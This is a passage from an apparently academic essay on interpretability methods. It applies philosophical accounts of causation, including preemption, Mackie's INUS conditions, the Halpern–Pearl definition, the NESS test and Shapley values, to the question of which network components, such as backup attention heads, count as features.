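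Joshi and colleagues' objection therefore applies fully to results reported only as averages. A paired experiment shows whether a component was necessary on a given prompt, but only relative to the replacement value. If the researcher replaces an activation with one from a harmless request and the model stops refusing, the original activation was necessary in that comparison. This doesn't show that the model would have complied if it had failed to recognise the request as harmful. Testing that claim requires knowing which change to the activation would remove the concept of harmfulness and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues also point out that extending a finding about one forward pass to other inputs requires a causal model of the network.

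### Does a dormant backup count?

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of redundant causation, overdetermination and preemption. Mueller illustrates them with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the case is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, it is preemption. In 2024, Mueller classed backup heads as preemption and noted that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later identified in GPT-2 small are plausible candidates.

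In a case of preemption, Mueller expects ordinary ablation to reveal the primary component but not the backup. This is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the loss of the primary, since otherwise ablation reveals neither.

Gong and colleagues' toy example of a backup makes the question precise if we give the backup's output its own variable. Let p be 1 when the primary works and b be 1 when the backup can work. The backup's output r is 1 only if b is 1 and p is 0, and the behaviour y occurs if p or r is 1.

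| Intervention | p | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the primary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the primary and hold r at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the keep-only test, either component alone produces the behaviour, so the backup belongs to a minimal sufficient set and counts as having a role. It arguably should count, because it is part of what the network can do, and a researcher who left it out could not explain why the behaviour survives the loss of the primary. But its output was 0 in the intact run, which is a reason to exclude it, since it contributed nothing to the behaviour the researcher set out to explain.

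In a similar case from Mackie, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members to do it. Mackie says that Smith and Jones caused the crime, although it would have happened without them. The other members could have committed it only if Smith and Jones had not, and that condition was absent. For Mackie, an INUS condition therefore caused a particular event only if the other parts of its sufficient condition were also present and any sufficient condition that does not include it was absent. The primary meets these requirements and the backup does not, because part of the backup's sufficient condition is that the primary is missing.

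If two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, neither bullet meets Mackie's requirements. Mackie accepts this result because people also hesitate to say that either one caused the death.

### Halpern and Pearl's answer

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more general way to identify the causes of a particular event. Halpern later simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Under the modified definition, a set of events caused an outcome if

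1. the events and the outcome all occurred;
2. changing the events would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) explains that Halpern distinguishes a necessity condition from a sufficiency condition in the Halpern–Pearl approach. The modified definition does not need a separate sufficiency condition, because the actual outcome must occur if the events and the other variables all keep their actual values.

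In the model of the backup, the primary is a cause because removing it while holding r at its actual value of 0 ends the behaviour. The last row of the table shows this case, which Gong and colleagues tested by freezing the backup name-movers at their original outputs. The backup is not a cause, because removing it does not change the behaviour, whichever variables the researcher holds at their actual values.

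The result is different for simultaneous causes. If both inputs to an OR gate are active, changing one while the other keeps its value does not change the output, so only the pair is a cause. Halpern accepts this because what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under the modified definition. When all components of the third network are active, the causes of the output are {A} and {B, D}, which are also its minimal blocking sets. B and D are therefore each part of a cause. If D were a backup that became active only when B was absent, B would be a cause by itself and D would not be part of any cause.

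The NESS test can give the same result if sufficiency is defined more strictly. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) defines a set of events as strongly sufficient if it remains sufficient when other events that actually occurred are added to it. In the model, b = 1 guarantees the behaviour because the backup takes over whenever the primary fails. But b = 1 is not strongly sufficient, because it no longer guarantees the behaviour when r is held at its actual value of 0. Denoising misses dormant backups for a similar reason, while the keep-only test lets them compute a new output, so the two tests use different notions of sufficiency.

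This answer has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on which variables the model includes. *Defaults and Normality* points out that a causal model needs a variable showing which of the two possible causes was the actual one. Without r, the model of the backup would look like an ordinary OR gate. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that one should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence for it, and that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate this principle. In a neural network, a researcher can get such evidence by measuring how much the supposed backup contributes in the intact run. The backup name-movers' contribution was small but not zero, so they were not completely dormant.

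The second weakness is that researchers have not agreed on one definition. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) combined Pearl's approach with the NESS idea in different ways to obtain twelve new definitions, one of which he considers superior. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's modified definition but also lists several later alternatives based on NESS.

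When defining features, it makes sense to distinguish having a role in the network's capacity for a behaviour from causing that behaviour on a particular prompt. The backup has such a role, but it did not cause the behaviour on a prompt where it contributed nothing.

### Averaging over contexts

Shapley values, which come from game theory, replace a yes-or-no definition with a score. The researcher starts with all components ablated and restores them one at a time in some order. A component's contribution is the change in the output when it is restored, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

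In the third network, A, B and D can be restored in six orders. Restoring A completes the behaviour in four of them, restoring B in one, and restoring D in one. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and E's is 0. In a monotone network with a yes-or-no outcome, the components with positive Shapley values are exactly those that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. No contribution can be negative in such a network, so a component's average contribution is positive if it makes a difference in at least one order.

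Shapley values add a measure of how much each component contributes to the NESS criterion, but this measure can mislead when components are interchangeable. If any one of ten components can produce a behaviour on its own, each gets a value of 0.1. A researcher who kept only components with values above 0.2 would discard all ten.

Without monotonicity, contributions can also cancel. If the behaviour occurs when exactly one of two components is active, each component contributes +1 when restored first and −1 when restored second, so both have a Shapley value of 0, although each is sufficient alone. Capdevielle and Cifuentes cite earlier criticism that Shapley values can be zero for relevant inputs and nonzero for irrelevant ones. But a nonzero value can be useful when the NESS criterion misses a component. In the network where one component subtracts x from the output, that component has a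 Shapley value of −x, although it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

Shapley values don't solve the problem of preemption either. In the keep-only test, a primary and a dormant backup behave like the two inputs of an OR gate, so each gets 1/2. The average also gives much of its weight to networks with many components missing, which may never occur in normal use. For a network with 144 heads, an exact calculation for one head again requires 2¹⁴³ combinations of the others, so researchers have to approximate it.

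### Explanation and control

A definition of a feature should suit the purpose. To explain why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher needs the components that contributed in that run, and Halpern's definition is a good choice because it leaves out dormant backups. The NESS criterion includes those backups, which the researcher also needs when explaining how the model would behave after pruning or further training, because they could take over. Mueller similarly argues that the components that directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model, but that understanding how it will generalise also requires some of the earlier components that build its intermediate features.

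Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, warns that people sometimes use "cause" for anything that contributed to a result and sometimes only for the contributions they consider most significant. He wants courts to settle the factual question of contribution separately from the question of legal responsibility. Interpretability researchers can similarly identify every component that plays a role first, and then decide which ones are large, specific or interesting enough to name as features.

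Researchers who want to control a model can produce a behaviour by activating just one minimal sufficient set, but to prevent it they have to disable a whole blocking set. In the model of the backup, they would have to remove both components. If they removed only the primary because it was the only actual cause, the behaviour would continue.
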